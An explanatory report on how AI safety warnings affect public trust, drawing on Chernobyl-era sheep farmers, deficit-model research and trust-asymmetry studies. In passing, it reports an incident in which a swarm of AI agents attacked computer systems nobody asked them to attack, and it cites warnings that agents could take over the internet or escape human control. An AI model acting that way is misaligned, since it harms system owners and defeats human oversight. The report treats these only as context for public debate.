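# Why AI safety messaging can erode public trust, and what communication research suggests

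## What is AI safety messaging, and which kinds of trust can it affect?

AI safety messaging is any public statement about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) or protection from them. Researchers, AI companies, officials and campaign groups all produce it. It covers dangers ranging from wrong chatbot answers to existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. In this report, a "warner" is anyone who publicly warns of such a danger.

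Most people who warn about AI want the public to take the danger seriously and support rules against it. Whether a warning achieves this, and how it affects their own standing, depends on four things that commentators often treat as one: belief in the risk, trust in those who warn, trust in those who build or regulate AI, and support for safety policy. These can move in different directions, so a person may come to fear AI more but believe the people who warn about it less.

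### Four kinds of message

The starkest messages warn of catastrophe. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence signed by hundreds of scientists and public figures. It reads, in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers explain on the statement's web page that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short text might open up discussion and show experts how many of their colleagues shared the worry. A warning like this is a claim about the world, and its truth does not depend on who signs it.

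A company's claim to be acting safely is different, because nobody can check it just by reasoning about AI. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in 2026 that it was working to put safety first wherever safety and speed conflict, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). That claim concerns the company's own conduct, so listeners have to rely on the company or on somebody who has looked inside it.

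Chatbot users also see safety messaging inside the product. OpenAI has long placed a line near ChatGPT's text box telling users that the chatbot can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Refusals are safety messages too, because a chatbot that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent is signaling danger, though only to the person who asked.

Campaigns for AI safety rules try to influence legislators through voters. In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, launched Protect What's Human, a multimillion-dollar campaign for US federal and state AI safety rules (announcement linked in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, a press release from the institute). Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning behind such campaigns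 in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that most people favour strong regulation of AI but rank AI low among public problems, and that elites and institutions decide policy on low-ranking issues. Campaigners therefore need to make AI a higher public priority to create "policy demand". In principle, a campaign could do this even if nobody trusted the campaigners.

One text can serve several of these purposes at once. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be capable of taking over the internet (Amodei, 2026). He also wrote that his company had tried to put "caution over speed and prudence over profit", and he called on governments to require other companies to adopt a safeguard that Anthropic was adopting voluntarily. A reader may accept the warning, doubt the company's description of itself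 and be undecided about the proposed rule.

### The main warnings, 2023 to September 2026

The recent run of prominent warnings began on 22 March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not do so quickly. They also wrote that decisions such as whether to risk losing control of civilisation "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did Elon Musk, and the letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May.

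The one-sentence extinction statement followed ten weeks later, on 30 May. It contained no request to anyone in particular, and its weight came from who had signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Bengio and his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, along with the heads of three leading labs: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei. Leaders from Meta had not signed.

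On 16 September 2025, Little, Brown published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both of whom had signed the 2023 statement. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) wrote for both decision-makers and ordinary readers. They claimed that if any group anywhere uses methods resembling today's to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, every person on Earth will die, and they added that they were "not exaggerating for effect."

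The Future of Life Institute followed on 22 October with a statement demanding a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that the work could proceed safely and "strong public buy-in" (quoted in Hardin). The signatories included Hinton, Prince Harry and Meghan, and Steve Bannon (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). They did not address the statement to anyone in particular, though governments would have to enforce such a ban.

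The next appeal came from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies, who published a letter to the US government on 28 July 2026, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The number of signatories later rose to 1,171, including Amodei. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked Washington to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, meaning AI research carried out by AI systems. This request was more modest than the one of March 2023, because the employees did not ask anybody to slow down yet. They wanted the option to do so because competition discourages any single company or country from slowing down alone.

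On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced in a public thread on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. The Associated Press reported that he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards AI that improves itself. He also wrote that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The thread had 173 million views by 25 September, according to *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026).

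Amodei's essay appeared on Saturday 12 September (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*), four days after the resignation. He in effect addressed it to rival companies and governments. He wrote that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks. He said two things had changed his mind. AI had begun to help build its own successors, which had sharply sped up progress since the summer. And in an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

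He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
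- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Pacing, he stressed, did not mean halting the training of models.

In March 2023, the appeal came mostly from people outside the leading labs and was addressed to the labs. Three and a half years later, in 2026, lab employees were appealing to governments. The shift isn't clear-cut, since three lab heads had already signed the extinction statement in 2023. But warnings now quite often come from people at AI companies, which makes any simple question about trust harder to answer.

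### Trust and trustworthiness

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes substantial disagreement among philosophers about what trust is and how it relates to reliance, belief and optimism. For the study of messaging, it is enough to define trust as the willingness to rely on someone's word or conduct because one believes in their competence and integrity. Integrity here means being honest and meaning well.

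Coxon's case shows that people can trust someone's competence and integrity to different degrees. His claim to competence is three years of research at two leading labs. On integrity, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he left Anthropic two months before his shares in the company would have vested, so he gave up money to leave, although he still held equity in OpenAI. But he had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about where the competitive pressure would lead. Someone could reasonably think him entirely honest, rely on him for an account of the mood inside the labs, and give less weight to his view of what might happen by 2030.

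The British philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued for years that trust works in this piecemeal way. In a public talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she says that sensible people reply "To do what?" when asked whether they trust schoolteachers. She would trust one teacher she knows to teach a class to read, but not to drive the school minibus.

O'Neill also separates trust, which people give, from trustworthiness, which belongs to the person or institution they are judging. *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) lists honesty, competence and reliability as her three tests of trustworthiness. She takes reliability to mean being consistently honest and competent, so the tests closely match the two grounds of trust. People can misjudge trustworthiness in either direction. Bernie Madoff's clients, for example, trusted him a great deal, although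 the financier cheated them out of billions of dollars over almost two decades. O'Neill therefore calls "more trust" a stupid aim and thinks people should aim to trust only the trustworthy.

On this view, a fall in trust is not in itself harmful. If a company advertises its caution but skimps on testing, the public is better off trusting it less. The same is true of someone who exaggerates the evidence for a risk. A fall in trust does harm when people stop relying on someone honest and knowledgeable, or when their doubts about one bad source spread to good ones.

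Applying the standard is harder, because outsiders cannot see what happens inside an AI lab. O'Neill and Bardrick point out that many failures of trustworthiness exploit this kind of gap in knowledge, and that publishing documents does little to close it if readers cannot understand or assess them. People need evidence they can use, and O'Neill argues that the best evidence comes from speakers who make themselves vulnerable. For example, she trusts the shop where she buys her socks because it takes them back without asking questions. Coxon's forfeited shares are evidence of this type. Outside evaluators could also provide it if they can report what a company would prefer to keep quiet.

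Trust is hard to measure. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, observed that people tell pollsters they distrust many kinds of institutions but keep relying on them. She thinks their behaviour is the better guide when they have alternatives. By that reasoning, someone who says they distrust chatbots but consults one every day does trust it for something. But O'Neill concedes that behaviour is poor evidence of trust or mistrust when it comes to public harms, because people cannot opt out of them. An AI catastrophe would be such a harm. Researchers who want to know whether the public trusts people who warn about AI must therefore rely largely on surveys, which she regards as weak evidence.

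### The objects of trust

A single message can affect trust in at least five things. Amodei's essay touches all of them:

| Object | What trusting it means | In the case of Amodei's essay |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | Believing that it is true | AI agents could soon cause catastrophic damage |
| The warner | Relying on the speaker's judgement and sincerity | Amodei himself |
| The AI company | Relying on it to act as it says | Anthropic will give evaluators real access |
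| The regulator | Relying on public bodies to make and enforce sound rules | Governments can hold every company to the same standard |
| The product | Relying on what it answers or does | Claude |

Two days after the essay appeared, the digital rights group Fight for the Future published a statement that treats these objects of trust separately. In *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the group's director, Evan Greer, said that people can't really trust anything "these self-interested billionaires" say, but that the public should believe them when they call their technology dangerous. She wanted strict regulation, and she wanted lawmakers to take advice from independent experts and affected communities rather than do whatever the industry told them. So she believed the claim, distrusted the warner and the company, and relied on Congress only conditionally.

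An executive who calls his own product dangerous is admitting something he has an obvious reason to hide, which makes the danger more believable, at least to listeners who don't suspect that the warning is marketing. But he is also telling listeners that he is building the product anyway, so the same admission can increase their belief in the risk and reduce their trust in him. Greer's group had campaigned against AI surveillance and warfare long before September 2026, so her statement doesn't prove that the essay lowered her trust in anyone. It does show that a person can believe in the risk and distrust the speaker without contradiction.

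Legitimacy is the public's acceptance that the people who made a rule or decision were entitled to make it and did so fairly. Someone can think Amodei is expert and sincere and still deny that he has any right to set the pace of AI development for everyone else. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm from AI more likely, but asks who should set the pace and whether an industry should police itself. He wants the public to take Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power.

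## Does explaining AI risk better win public trust?

Karpf and Greer both think AI could do serious harm, and neither trusts the executives who say so. Explaining the danger more clearly would do little to win their trust. Anyone who writes a book or an open letter about AI risk presumably hopes that readers who understand the danger will take it more seriously, and perhaps think better of whoever explained it. This hope relies on what science communication researchers call the deficit model, the assumption that people distrust or oppose experts because they lack knowledge, and that more information will change their minds. Researchers have argued about it for almost forty years.

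Wang's *Dismantling the deficit model of science communication* divides the classical deficit model into three claims: the facts that scientists pass to laypeople will fill gaps in their knowledge, change their attitudes or behaviour in the way the scientists want, and increase their trust in science. The first claim can hold while the others fail. Wang cites research in which people who learned about the cancer risks of alcohol changed their beliefs but kept drinking as before.

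### Where the deficit model came from

Critics often trace the model to the Royal Society's *The public understanding of science* (1985), a report by a group under the geneticist Walter Bodmer. Miller, Bauer and colleagues recall in *The Public Understanding of Science* that British scientists felt under attack in the Thatcher years, and that the Society decided it had to address public ignorance and indifference. In the report, Bodmer's group told scientists they had a duty to speak to the public, and science communication in Britain expanded in the following years.

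Brian Wynne, a critic of the "deficit model" who studied science and the public at Lancaster University, first used the term in a draft paper for a workshop in May 1988, according to *Digging for the roots of the deficit model* (Nerlich, 2017). He thought the conventional approach blamed the public for a problem that lay partly with scientific institutions. *Misunderstanding science?* (Irwin and Wynne, 1996) later gathered case studies of how people deal with expert advice, including work by Alan Irwin and two colleagues on communities living with local hazards.

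Nerlich doubts that the Bodmer report held the deficit model that its critics attacked. The report said that better understanding would improve public decisions, "not because the 'right' decisions would then be made", but because informed decisions tend to be better ones. But she also reprints a passage that does sound like the deficit model, in which the report observes that people who know more science are keener on basic research and concludes that scientists need to explain its value. Many working scientists also sound as if they hold this view. In a 2014 survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which Wang cites, 84% said that the public's lack of scientific knowledge was a major problem for science.

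### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

The best-known evidence against the model comes from *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992). The paper draws on long interviews with hill sheep farmers in the Lake District, in north-west England, about the advice they received after the Chernobyl nuclear accident.

In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from Chernobyl onto the British uplands. Scientists and politicians said the effects would be negligible, but on 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in several areas, including Cumbria. Scientists expected contamination to fall below the limit within about three weeks, which farmers could accept because hardly any hill lambs are ready for sale before late August. After three weeks, the government extended the ban indefinitely. Across the UK, restrictions covered around 9,800 holdings and more than four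 million sheep, according to the Food Standards Agency's *Post-Chernobyl monitoring and controls survey reports*. The agency lifted the last restrictions on 1 June 2012, almost 26 years after the ban began.

The scientists were wrong about the soil. Their model came from observations of alkaline clay, which binds caesium chemically, so they expected rain to wash the caesium into the ground, where it would stay locked up. Lambs would take in one dose and then recover. But the fells have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile, so roots keep taking it up and sheep keep eating it with the grass. Researchers had studied how upland peat erodes, but not how caesium moves through it chemically. The Macaulay Institute's *Radiocaesium* confirms that the early predictions failed for these highly organic soils. The mistake took about two years to come out.

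The farmers weren't soil chemists and did not spot this error. They knew other things that the scientists needed to know:

- Officials advised them to keep lambs longer on the cleaner grass of the valleys. Valley grass is so scarce on a hill farm that, as one farmer put it, the land would "be reduced to a desert in days".
- Scientists fenced sheep into plots on the fellside to test whether bentonite, a mineral, would bind the caesium. Farmers warned them that sheep used to roaming open fells would lose condition in pens and ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, then quietly abandoned the trial for the reasons the farmers had given.
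- Scientists kept advising farmers to hold on to their lambs because contamination would soon fall. Farmers who did so lost their compensation, since they had not sold within the prescribed period.

The last of these seems especially damaging because trusting the experts left people worse off, and the experts did not share the harm.

The distrust then spread to a question on which the scientists had better evidence. The Sellafield nuclear complex, formerly called Windscale, is close to the contaminated fells, and many farmers suspected that the caesium came from there. Scientists replied that measurements of the deposits showed Chernobyl's "fingerprint", its ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134. Caesium-134 decays much faster, so the ratio rises as fallout ages. It was about two to one in Chernobyl's fallout and about ten to one in the older material typical of Sellafield.

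When Wynne's team asked doubtful farmers why they did not accept this, many started talking about 1957, when a reactor at Windscale caught fire and the authorities kept much of what happened secret. The interviewers at first thought this did not answer their question, but later realised that it did. The farmers could not check an isotope ratio, so they considered how the same institutions had treated them before. The fingerprint also turned out to be less clear than the scientists had claimed. Officials later admitted that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl and that the rest had come from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

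Wynne puts much of the loss of credibility down to the scientists' manner. They gave unqualified assurances that proved wrong, and did not admit to a serious mistake. Hill farmers deal with uncertainty all the time and would have understood "we don't know". "They'd have been far better to keep their traps shut and wait," one farmer said. Farmers also saw how messy the measurements were, which made public statements without any doubt hard to believe. In one flock, 13 or 14 sheep failed the radiation test, but only three failed when the inspector tested them again.

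The farmers doubted both grounds of trust, competence and integrity. Some thought the scientists were arrogant and ignorant, and others thought they had known the truth all along and were covering it up. The two accusations can't both be true of the same prediction. Wynne thinks it is a mistake to look for consistent beliefs here, because the farmers were united by a feeling that outsiders threatened their way of life. A simpler explanation is that a farmer who can't tell whether an official is mistaken or lying has a good reason to ignore the advice either way.

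A single case is limited evidence. Wynne interviewed people in one community whose livelihoods were at stake, after an unusually bad forecast. He had no comparison group of farmers who received the same wrong forecast with its uncertainties spelled out, so we can't tell how much credibility the scientists lost through false certainty and how much through being wrong. Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical review of Irwin and Wynne's book, questioned whether the talk of social identities added much to the story. The sociologists Collins and Evans returned to the case in arguing that scholars had gone too far in dissolving the boundary between experts and the public. The farmers were themselves experts on sheep and fells, so their success doesn't show that any layperson's view of any technical question deserves equal weight.

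### What the surveys show

If the deficit model is right, people who know more about science should view it more favorably. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) tested this with 193 nationally representative surveys from 40 countries, mostly from between 1989 and 2004. The researchers used the raw data, so they could adjust for age, sex and education in the same way in every survey. Respondents had taken short true-or-false quizzes, with items such as "Lasers work by focusing sound waves", and had also answered attitude questions, such as whether modern science does more harm than good.

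Overall, a person whose knowledge score was one standard deviation higher had attitudes that were 0.08 of a standard deviation more favourable. This association was real but tiny. It was larger, at 0.14, between general knowledge and general attitudes to science. It was roughly zero between general knowledge and attitudes to genetically modified food, and slightly negative for environmental science. One of the environmental questions asked whether science would solve environmental problems with little change to our way of life, so a well-informed person might have had good reasons to give the less "favourable" answer.

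Knowledge of the specific subject may matter more. Allum and colleagues report that when they used a quiz on biology and genetics instead of general science, the link between knowledge and attitudes to genetically modified food returned to about its usual strength. Adding up the coefficients in their model gives a smaller figure, about 0.07. Biology knowledge predicted attitudes to environmental science even better, which doesn't fit the idea that relevant knowledge matters more.

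A much larger follow-up supports the basic finding. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) used a 2018 survey of 149,014 people in 144 countries and found that people who knew more were more positive about science in every country except Morocco. The standardised association was 0.16, close to the earlier result. However, the survey measured knowledge with only three questions, one of which was whether the respondent had ever heard of a vaccine.

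Both studies show that knowledge of this kind explains very little of the difference in people's attitudes to science. They don't show that knowledge causes a favourable attitude, since people who like science might well learn more about it. Neither study measured trust in any particular speaker, and someone can view science favourably but still distrust a given scientist.

Climate change is a closer parallel to AI risk, because there too scientists want the public to worry more. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk from climate change from 0 to 10, and tested their scientific knowledge and their skill with numbers. If the deficit model were right, people who scored higher on the tests would have been more worried. They were very slightly less worried. The correlation with perceived risk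 was -0.05 for science literacy and -0.09 for numeracy. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* gives the comparison as average scores, with the less concerned answering 12.6 of 22 questions correctly and the more concerned 12.3.

Values made a far bigger difference. Kahan and colleagues sorted people by how much they favoured social hierarchy over equality, and individual self-reliance over collective provision. Hierarchical individualists rated the risk at 3.15 on average, and egalitarian communitarians at 7.4. The two groups were most divided among people with the most scientific skill, because higher scores went with slightly more concern among the egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and less among the hierarchical individualists (-0.12). The gap over nuclear power also widened as scientific skill rose.

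Kahan and colleagues argue that a person's opinion about the climate has almost no effect on the climate, but can greatly affect how friends and coworkers treat them. It therefore makes sense for people to believe what their group believes, and clever people are better at finding reasons for it. The researchers call this explanation provisional and say it needs experimental support. A survey taken at one point in time can't show why the gap grew with skill. The survey also measured how serious people thought the risk was, not whether they trusted climate scientists, and the paper lists trust in communicators as a separate obstacle.

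### The case for information

Besley and Yeo, in *The Evidence Against the Deficit Model*, a commentary published in *Science Communication* in July 2026, argue that people misread this research when they conclude that facts don't matter. The evidence shows only a weak link between one type of knowledge, the textbook type, and favourable attitudes to science. There is also substantial evidence that communication can change beliefs and feelings if it tells people about risks and benefits, what others do and approve of, what they themselves can do, and why the speaker deserves trust. Besley and Yeo say this holds even for well-designed one-way messages.

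This seems to be the right reading of Allum's study. Knowing whether lasers focus sound waves doesn't help anyone decide whether to eat a modified tomato, so it would be surprising if that knowledge changed many minds. The correlation is weak evidence of what would happen if someone explained the tomato's actual risks. Besley and Yeo's list also includes much more than facts about the hazard. To cover everything on it, someone giving a warning would have to discuss their own record and what the listener can do. This is quite different from the deficit model that Wynne criticised.

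A practical method for working out which information people need comes from Morgan and Fischhoff (2023), in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*. A mental model is a person's working idea of how something happens. The method has five steps:

1. Ask members of the audience what decisions they face, and ask scientists what they know that bears on them.
2. Draw the science as a diagram in which arrows show which factors affect which outcomes.
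3. Interview people from the audience in an open-ended way, so that they describe the issue in their own terms.
4. Compare the interviews with the diagram. Where people raise something that the experts left out, add it, and bring in another expert if necessary.
5. Write a message that fills the gaps that matter, and test it by asking people to think aloud as they read.

Interviews about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, show why the third step is worth the effort. People assumed that radon permanently contaminated a home, as toxic waste would, but the problem is quite easy to fix. Telling them more about the danger without correcting this belief would only have made them feel more helpless. In Kenya, farmers turned down a disinfectant dip that would have made poultry safer to eat. The experts had the knowledge deficit in this case, because they had not realised that shoppers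 were afraid of the disinfectant.

Morgan and Fischhoff expect the method to build trust because it respects what people want to know. That is plausible, but they report no measurements of trust, and their examples are about what people understood.

### Why the deficit model survives

Simis, Madden and colleagues (2016), in *The lure of rationality*, give four reasons why scientists still use the deficit model after decades of criticism. Scientists learn to change their minds when the evidence changes, and assume that other people do the same. Their degrees rarely include training in communication or social science. Many think of "the public" as a group to which they don't belong. And the model suits policymakers, because nearly everyone supports more education, and trust is much harder to legislate for.

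Simis and colleagues' own data are suggestive at best. They surveyed scientists at one large American university and found that those who thought better of the social sciences were a little less inclined to the deficit model, but the result passed only a lenient test of statistical significance. When they asked what "the public" brought to mind, three-quarters of the coded answers described other people, and 18% were openly negative ("most people are idiots"). They also acknowledge an awkward implication of their position. If scientists keep using the model because nobody has taught them the research against it, the remedy is to fill a gap in their knowledge, which is what the deficit model prescribes. Yeo co-wrote this essay too, so her 2026 commentary qualifies a critique she helped make.

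AI safety researchers may have a further reason to rely on explanation. They can explain how a system might come to pursue goals that nobody intended, but they can't make a company answerable to the public. It is natural for them to offer the help they can give and hope it is what people need.

### Have people who discount extinction risk misunderstood it?

None of the surveys above asked about AI, so their numbers don't carry over, and it isn't clear whether knowing more about AI should make people more or less favourable to it. If attitudes to AI follow the pattern for science in general, people who know more will be slightly more favourable, and teaching the public about AI could make people a little less worried. If they follow the pattern for environmental science in Allum's data, people who know more will be slightly less confident that things will turn out well. Using AI could also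 make people either more or less worried. Someone who watches a chatbot make a silly mistake may find talk of a takeover absurd, while someone who sees an AI agent finish a day's work in an hour may start to wonder whether it could happen.

Either side can also use the deficit model. An enthusiast can say that people fear AI because they don't understand it, and someone warning about its risks can say that people don't fear it enough for the same reason. Both can then avoid asking whether the other person has a point.

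Some people have surely misunderstood the argument for extinction risk. They may think it requires a machine that is conscious or hates us, rather than a very capable system with the wrong goals. Explanation is the right response to that. But misunderstanding can't account for all the skepticism, because experts disagree too. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, and has for years dismissed the fears they express. Someone who replies that he knows how neural networks work but has not grasped the argument about where they lead is close to using "has not understood" to mean "does not agree".

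A fairer test would borrow the interviews from the mental-models method. Researchers would ask people to explain the argument for extinction risk in their own words, and only then ask how likely they think extinction is. The results would give the deficit model some support if people who can explain the argument well are much more worried than those who can't, but not if many who explain it well are still unworried. Randomised tests of AI risk messages instead measure whether reading a message changes people's answers.

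The method would also be harder to apply to AI than it was to radon. Its second step requires experts to agree on roughly what causes what, and they don't agree about extinction risk. It also starts from a decision the listener has to make. A homeowner can test for radon and install a fan. Someone who becomes convinced that AI could kill everyone can vote, sign a petition or write to a legislator, but will reasonably suspect that none of this makes much difference on its own. Kahan and colleagues argue that people in that situation have the most reason to go along with their friends. For climate change, they recommend using messengers from different cultural camps, so that no group feels it must give up its values to accept the science. The 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, which both Prince Harry and Steve Bannon signed, at least fits that advice.

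People who understand the argument may also be weighing things unrelated to how AI works, such as who benefits, which is a reasonable concern. The 2018 survey that Sturgis and colleagues used measured attitudes to science partly by asking whether scientists' work benefits "people like you". If someone expects AI companies to keep the profits while everyone else bears the risk, explaining runaway AI won't resolve that complaint. The complaint might even make them more open to strict rules but less willing to listen to the company executives who propose them.

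Trust also depends on who is accountable. In Cumbria, the farmers bore the losses from the forecasters' mistakes. A worker who hears that AI development must slow down, or that it is safe to continue, will often find that nobody is accountable if the advice is bad. Outside evaluators with real access to the labs, of the kind Amodei proposed, would partly address this, as would a regulator with the power to punish false safety claims. A better explanation of the risk would not, because the listener would still depend just as much on the speaker.

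Whether AI will escape human control doesn't depend on who profits or how arrogant the people warning about it were, so a person who rejects the claim for those reasons alone is making a mistake. But most people can't check the argument for themselves, just as the farmers couldn't check an isotope ratio, so they have to decide how far to trust the people making it. The secrecy of 1957 helped the farmers judge how much weight to give an official assurance, even though it was not evidence of where the caesium had come from.

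## Why is trust easier to lose than to gain?

Bad news lowers trust more than good news of a similar size raises it, a pattern researchers call trust asymmetry. At the time of the Chernobyl fallout, Cumbrian farmers still held the secrecy around the 1957 Windscale fire against the authorities. Almost thirty years without another reactor fire seem to have done little to make up for it. If the pattern holds for AI, one incident could undo the trust a company had built through years of careful work, and one exposed exaggeration could do the same to someone who warns about AI risks.

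### Slovic's power plant

Most of this research starts from a small survey reported in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993). Paul Slovic, an American psychologist who studies how people judge risk, and his colleagues asked 103 college students to imagine a large nuclear power plant in their community. The students read 45 invented news items about the plant, some good, such as that the managers lived nearby, and some bad, such as that the managers had put off safety inspections to meet a monthly production quota. For each item, the students said whether it would raise or lower their trust in the managers, then rated how strongly, from 1 (a very small impact) to 7 (a very powerful one). They rated each item as though it were the only one, according to the archived record of the data, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic, 1998).

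Bad news generally affected the students' trust more than good news did. When an item said the county medical examiner had reported that people living near the plant were less healthy than average for the region, 50% of the students rated the impact on their trust at 6 or 7, compared with only 18.3% when the item said they were healthier than average. The most damaging items included falsified records, employees drunk on the job and a safety problem that officials had covered up.

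Only one piece of good news had a substantial effect. It described a board of local citizens and environmentalists that would monitor the plant and have legal authority to shut it down if they believed it was unsafe. It got a 6 or 7 from 38.4% of the students, a share that would have been unremarkable for a bad event. An advisory board without that authority had much less effect, so the power to close the plant seems to have mattered more than the consultation. That fits O'Neill's view that the best evidence of trustworthiness comes from people who make themselves vulnerable, as managers do when they let a board close their plant but not when they only promise to be careful.

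One reason Slovic gives is that bad events are easier to see, because an accident or a lie happens on a particular day, while good management mostly consists of nothing going wrong. He asks how many good events a day of safe operation should count as. Another reason is that people give bad events more weight once they notice them. Rozin and Royzman, in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, argue that humans and other animals generally do this, and that the tendency is partly innate and partly learned. One of their examples is that a cockroach can spoil a good meal by touching it, while no delicacy makes a plate of cockroaches appetising.

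Slovic also thinks people find sources of bad news more credible, and that distrust reinforces itself. People avoid those they distrust, so they miss experiences that might change their minds, and they interpret new events in light of what they already believe. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, people who trusted the industry pointed out that the safety systems had contained most of the radiation, while those who distrusted it thought the operators hadn't understood what was happening and had been lucky.

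Slovic regards conflicts over risk as a side effect of participatory democracy, amplified by technological and social changes, rather than as a sign that the public is ignorant or irrational. Reporters and campaign groups look for failures and have little reason to publicise a year without any.

The survey is fairly weak evidence about how trust changes in real life. The students were predicting their reactions to hypothetical events and had no history with the managers. Most of the good and bad events also differed in size. A cover-up is a bigger event than a year without problems, so it should affect trust more. The two items about the neighbours' health are the fairest comparison because they differ only in whether the news is good or bad.

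### Bad news or prior opinion?

An alternative explanation is that people accept news that fits the opinion they already have. Many people disliked nuclear power before researchers asked them about a hypothetical plant. If most people in a survey dislike an industry, bad news about it will have more effect on average than good news, even if nobody gives extra weight to bad news as such.

*New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) found that bad news about a nuclear plant counted for more than good news, but that people who already trusted the industry saw good news as more positive, and bad news as less negative, than people who distrusted it. *Trust in Risky Messages* (White, Pahl and colleagues, 2003) also found that people put more trust in messages that matched their prior attitude to the hazard.

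To separate the two explanations, researchers need to sort people by opinion before comparing the effects of good and bad news. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, did this with a questionnaire about genetically modified (GM) food, which 396 people in Britain completed. British opinion leaned against GM food, so an overall asymmetry could have come from either cause. The two explanations make different predictions for people with different opinions:

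| Opinion of GM food | If bad news always weighs more | If people favour news that fits their opinion | What Poortinga and Pidgeon found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against | Bad news has more effect | Bad news has more effect | People read events in line with their opinion |
| In favour | Bad news has more effect | Good news has more effect | People read events in line with their opinion |
| In between | Bad news has more effect | Both have about the same effect | Bad news had more effect |

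The two explanations predict the same reactions from opponents of GM food but different ones from supporters, who mostly behaved as the prior-opinion account predicts. Yet people without a firm view still reacted more strongly to bad news than to good news, even though they had no strong opinion for it to confirm. So the asymmetry appears to be real, but mainly among undecided people. Researchers can't randomly assign people an opinion of GM food, however, so the undecided may have differed from the others in other ways that also affected their answers.

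In *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, White and Eiser (2005) found that the asymmetry was stronger for news about specific events than for news about general policies, and stronger for more dangerous industries than for less dangerous ones. Many of Slovic's good news items described ongoing practices, such as careful training, while much of his bad news was about particular incidents. That difference may explain part of his result.

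If these findings carry over to AI, committed enthusiasts will dismiss an incident, committed opponents will dismiss a safety report, and trust asymmetry will mostly affect the people in between. That group is probably large, since most people rank AI low among public problems. AI companies are at a further disadvantage because they tend to publish their good news as policies and frameworks, while their bad news arrives as incidents. A specific piece of good news, such as a company delaying a release to fix a flaw that an outside evaluator found, might do more for trust than another policy, but these studies did not test that.

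Poortinga and Pidgeon also found that people considered certain measures especially important for maintaining trust in how the government regulated GM crops: labels on GM products, public consultation, company liability for any damage, and a test that could detect GM produce. Like the citizens' board with the power to close the plant, most of these would let people check a company or hold it responsible for its mistakes without having to think well of it first.

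### Why a warning may be easier to believe than a reassurance

People usually discuss trust asymmetry as a problem for those who run something dangerous, but it also affects those who warn about danger. If people find bad news more credible, they should believe a warning more readily than a safety claim backed by equally good evidence.

*Better Negative than Positive* (Siegrist and Cvetkovich, 2001) tested this in three studies of possible health hazards. In the first, people trusted research that found a health risk more than research that found little risk, however credible the source was. In the second, people had more confidence in results that indicated greater risk. In the third, people had more confidence in animal tests of a food additive when the tests indicated harm to humans than when they found the additive harmless.

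It makes some sense that trust is easier to lose than to gain. Tests can establish harm more firmly than safety, because a test that finds no harm may have missed it. If an AI model helps a tester plan an attack, the tester knows that it can, but if it refuses, the tester knows only that it refused those particular requests. Ignoring a real danger is also often worse than taking an unnecessary precaution.

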